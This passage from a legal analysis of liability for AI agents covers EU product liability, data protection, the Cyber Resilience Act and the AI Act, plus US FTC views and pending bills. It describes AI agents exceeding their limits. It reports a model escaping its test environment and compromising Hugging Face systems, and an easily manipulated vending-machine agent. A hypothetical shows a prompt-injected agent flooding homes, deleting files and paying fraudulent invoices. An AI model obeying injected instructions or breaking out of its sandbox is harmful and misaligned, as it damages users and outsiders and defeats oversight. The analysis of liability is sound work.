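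Makers can also insure their promises. CrowdStrike's own staff manage protection for customers of its Falcon Complete service, so the company can see and control much of the risk it covers. It gives these customers a limited warranty for certain costs of a breach, and has bought insurance against having to pay. An agent platform could offer something similar to customers who keep permissions narrow.

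An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused it. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that Delaware's Supreme Court revived two such suits on 13 February 2026. Insurers had paid customers of the software company Blackbaud after a ransomware attack and wanted to recover the money together. The justices held that the insurers had adequately alleged a breach of contract.

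The ruling makes it easier for insurers to recover some of the cost from a maker, which individual customers with small losses would seldom try to do. But an insurer that takes over a contract claim is generally bound by the contract's limits. If an insurer paid the retailer's $5 million and then sued the model provider under a 12-month cap, it could recover no more than the retailer's $24,000.

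## What statutes and bills assign to makers and deployers

A cap in a contract limits what the customer can recover, but a statute can give injured people outside the contract a claim that the cap does not reduce. Statutes can also require precautions before anyone suffers a loss. Some of the main laws and bills attach duties to a weakness in a product, others to the access someone grants, and others to the harm that follows. Which of these a law uses largely decides whether the maker or the deployer is responsible.

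### AI systems as products in European law

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage to establish liability, but not that the maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

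Software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or rents it online, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A major update may bring an older agent under the new rules. The law generally treats the updated agent as a new product if the update increases the risk and changes the agent's performance or purpose in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.

The retailer in the opening example could also be a manufacturer. The definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use, which seems to cover assembling a support agent from a model, a framework and a connector. The framework's volunteers would not be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

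### When a security weakness is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The directive's explanatory recitals confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. A court must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The vendor of an agent for answering email should therefore expect a court to consider what happens when a customer connects the agent to an inbox and a database.

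Model providers publish warnings about prompt injection, but under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Makers have a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would be little help with prompt injection, because every provider knows about the problem and the defence doesn't cover a known defect merely because nobody knows how to remove it.

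An agent vulnerable to injection isn't necessarily defective. A maker could argue that the public doesn't expect an agent to resist every attack, and the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. Courts will have to decide how much resistance people are entitled to expect. That standard is less definite than Dempsey's test of a reasonable alternative design, and it could leave a maker liable for a weakness that no affordable design would have removed.

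### One hijacked agent, a family and a design studio

Suppose a company begins selling an agent in Europe in 2027, and the agent manages files, payments and heating. A family uses it at home, and a design studio, which is a limited company, uses it at work. An attacker sends both the same hostile email. Each agent turns off the heating in freezing weather, deletes files and pays a false invoice. A court finds the agent defective.

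| What the agent does | Family's loss | Family's claim under the directive | Studio's loss | Studio's claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, so a pipe bursts and floods the rooms | €8,000 | €8,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| Deletes files that have no backup | €2,000 to recover photographs | €2,000 | €200,000 of client work | €0 |
| Pays a false invoice | €1,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €0 |
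| Total | €11,000 | €10,000 | €270,000 | €0 |

The family can recover for damage to its property and for the cost of restoring private data. It can't recover the stolen €1,000, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The studio can recover nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. It would have to sue under its contract, which would usually cap damages at a year's fees, or under another part of national law.

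The directive covers property that someone uses for both work and private life, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. A freelance designer working from home could therefore claim for a ruined laptop but not for the client files on it.

### A stranger's crime and someone else's credential

The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family. Under the directive, liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, and the recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

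The same rule strongly affects who answers for the blast radius. Suppose the family rents its home from a housing company, which runs the agent and has let it control the heating when it needed only to read the thermostat. The housing company is a third party in the family's claim against the maker. The maker would still owe the full €8,000 for the flood, even though narrower access would have prevented it. This corresponds to the rule that the vendor owes the whole loss in the earlier example of two retailers with the same faulty connector. The maker could try to recover a share from the housing company, if national law allows it.

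A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the family's own negligence contributed to the damage, for instance by failing to install a security update. If a court put the family's share at 25%, the claim would fall from €10,000 to €7,500. But the family would have a good argument against a reduction if the maker had never announced the update, as happened to Cursor's customers, or if the product had asked for every permission during installation. Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration.

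The directive also makes the component's maker and the agent's maker jointly and severally liable if a defective component makes the agent defective, so the family can collect the full amount from either. The component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect resulted from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. A model provider might use this defence if the agent's designer let it change the heating after reading any stranger's email.

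A small software firm can protect itself differently, by getting the company that builds its component into a product to agree not to seek repayment from it. That agreement binds only the two companies. No contract can limit or exclude the family's claim under the directive, and national law can't cap the amount.

Once the family has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the product lacks logs that the law requires. The maker may rebut either presumption.

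### Leaked records and the data protection rules

The opening example would mostly fall outside the directive, because nobody's files were destroyed. Under the recitals, a leak is distinct from the destruction of data, and a privacy infringement alone doesn't trigger liability. If the retailer's customers were in Europe, they would rely instead on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

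The GDPR deals more directly than product liability law with how much data an agent can reach. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the retailer, must limit access to what each purpose needs and take appropriate security measures. Giving an agent 500,000 records to answer one complaint would be hard to defend. People can claim for financial loss and for distress. In December 2023, in a case about the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse after a hack can count as damage. It also held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, though a successful hack isn't proof that it was inadequate.

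A model provider that handles the records on the retailer's behalf has narrower duties, and is liable if it breaks the rules for such service providers or ignores the retailer's lawful instructions. A vendor that supplies software without handling the data generally has no duty to the customers under this law, even if a flaw in that software let the attacker in. Under European law, whoever held the data and granted the access is therefore mainly responsible for a leak, whereas the maker is mainly responsible for a flooded home.

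The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make ordinary negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Businesses such as the design studio could have benefited as well as consumers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as part of renewed calls for legislation.

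### Finding and reporting flaws before anyone sues

The duties in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) mainly concern the flaw. The act covers products with digital elements, which include software that a vendor sells for customers to install. It usually doesn't cover a service that runs entirely online, unless the service is part of such a product. The act would probably cover the retailer's downloaded connector but might not cover its rented language model, although the liability directive treats both as products.

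Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must check that third-party components, including free ones, don't compromise its product's security. A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with it in its own product. If the maker has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation.

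This would change some of the incentives behind the dispute over MCP. A company that sold an agent built on a faulty development kit would have to address the weakness even if the kit's maintainers called it intended behaviour. The maintainers would receive the report and any fix, but the act wouldn't guarantee that they accepted either. Volunteers have no duties as manufacturers under the act. Organisations that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities can't fine them for breaching them.

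The reporting rules began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. Makers must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on the following timetable.

| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
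| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notice |

Makers must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do to protect themselves. A weakness that only researchers have demonstrated doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline, so the rule might not have helped Cursor's customers while Mindgard waited for an answer. But from December 2027, makers must generally publish information about a vulnerability after releasing a fix.

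The act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, whatever the maker intended, so it could cover prompt injection. The act also requires products, on the basis of a risk assessment, to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Applying that requirement to every possible injection would keep most agents off the market, so regulators will probably have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

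Makers are also partly responsible for the blast radius, because they must ship products with secure default settings and design them to reduce the impact of an incident. A connector that offered access to all the records or none might fail those requirements. The act largely does not regulate which credential the customer chooses, so a retailer that rejected a narrow default and opened the whole database would not violate the act.

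Fines for makers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't compensate people harmed by a flaw, but it can help them claim compensation under the liability directive, because courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

### The AI Act and the purpose of an agent

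The EU's AI Act divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a system is high-risk because of its role in certain regulated products or its intended use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent's reach doesn't determine whether it is high-risk. The retailer's agent would probably not be, however many records it could open.

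If the retailer instead used the agent to decide which customers could buy on credit, the agent would probably fall into the high-risk category. This change of purpose could also give the retailer the legal duties of a system provider.

For a high-risk system, the provider must build in protection against attacks, while the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from that duty, but providers of general-purpose models are not. These agreements could help customers who can't see inside much of what they rent, because they require suppliers to share information before anything fails.

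Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and include giving documentation to companies that build on those models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and protect them against theft and tampering.

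Gardhouse and colleagues question whether duties based on stable roles and uses suit agents, since an agent can take on new tasks after deployment. They describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent ran a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. People could easily manipulate the agent, but selling snacks isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. The agent's limited budget probably did more to contain the loss than the Act would have.

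In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) approves of European rules that follow an action from provider to deployer, but objects that the duties for frontier models still centre on the model. The criticism fits the retailer's case, because a provider can test a model thoroughly without learning that a customer has connected it to 500,000 records.

### California removes one defence

California's AB 316 came into force on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, as the Canadian tribunal understood it, would fail for a similar reason.

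AB 316 applies to claims over the harm, but it doesn't decide who pays. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Defendants may dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame one another, as the retailer and its model provider probably would.

The law also doesn't bar a company from arguing that a hijacked agent did what a criminal told it to do. The company would be blaming the attacker, not the agent's autonomy, so the argument's success would depend on ordinary tort rules about foreseeable crimes.

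### The FTC chairman on tools and their instructions

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to language that treats AI agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him comparing agents to an ordinary tool. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

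The comparison works well when a company gives its own agent a bad instruction, but less well for prompt injection, where the instruction comes from a stranger. The FTC would then have to ask who left the agent open to strangers' instructions and who let it do so much in response to them.

Ferguson's earlier position suggests he wouldn't automatically hold the model's maker responsible. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson would hold the provider of a product with lawful uses responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. But Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, on the day he dissented in Rytr, for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A maker that promised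 a secure agent while knowing how easily attackers could control it would look more like DoNotPay than Rytr.

Ferguson also said audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrolled systems were doing what people had told them to. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need permanent records of who authorised a task, which permissions they granted and which limits the system enforced. Those records would help an investigator distinguish the flaw from its blast radius. However, Brinsa rightly calls the speech an enforcement instinct rather than law, since it created no new legal duty.

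The commission has since begun to test the limits of its existing powers. The Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others but declined further comment. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. An enforcement action might change a company's conduct, but private citizens can't sue under the federal ban.

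### Bills for people outside the transaction

Rules that depend on contracts or consumer protection are hardest to apply when an outsider is harmed, because the outsider may have bought nothing from anyone involved. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (Settra, 2026) recounts an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

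Hacking laws may not give the outsider a remedy. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said in Senate testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents' actions. The main federal statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, but a developer whose agent breaks into another company's system may have intended only to run a test. The outsider could still claim negligence, but might then face the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

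*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. If the experts are right, relying on lawsuits would leave some outsiders with nobody they could successfully sue.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would go further than the 2023 US strategy on software, which aimed to hold companies liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

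A rule of this kind suits a developer that runs its own model, because the developer controls both the flaw and its reach, and liability gives it a reason to reduce both. The rule is harder to apply to the retailer, whose customers are third parties. The attacker intended the leak, but the retailer and the model provider did not, so lawmakers would need to say whose intention counts. They would also need to let the developer recover part of the cost from a deployer that had granted needless access. Otherwise, the deployer would have little financial reason to limit access.

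Two other bills would make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a 2025 bill, describes claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. Private claimants, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could bring these claims. The bill's text defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party's use, and expressly includes developers. A company that both builds and runs an agent could therefore be liable as both developer and deployer.
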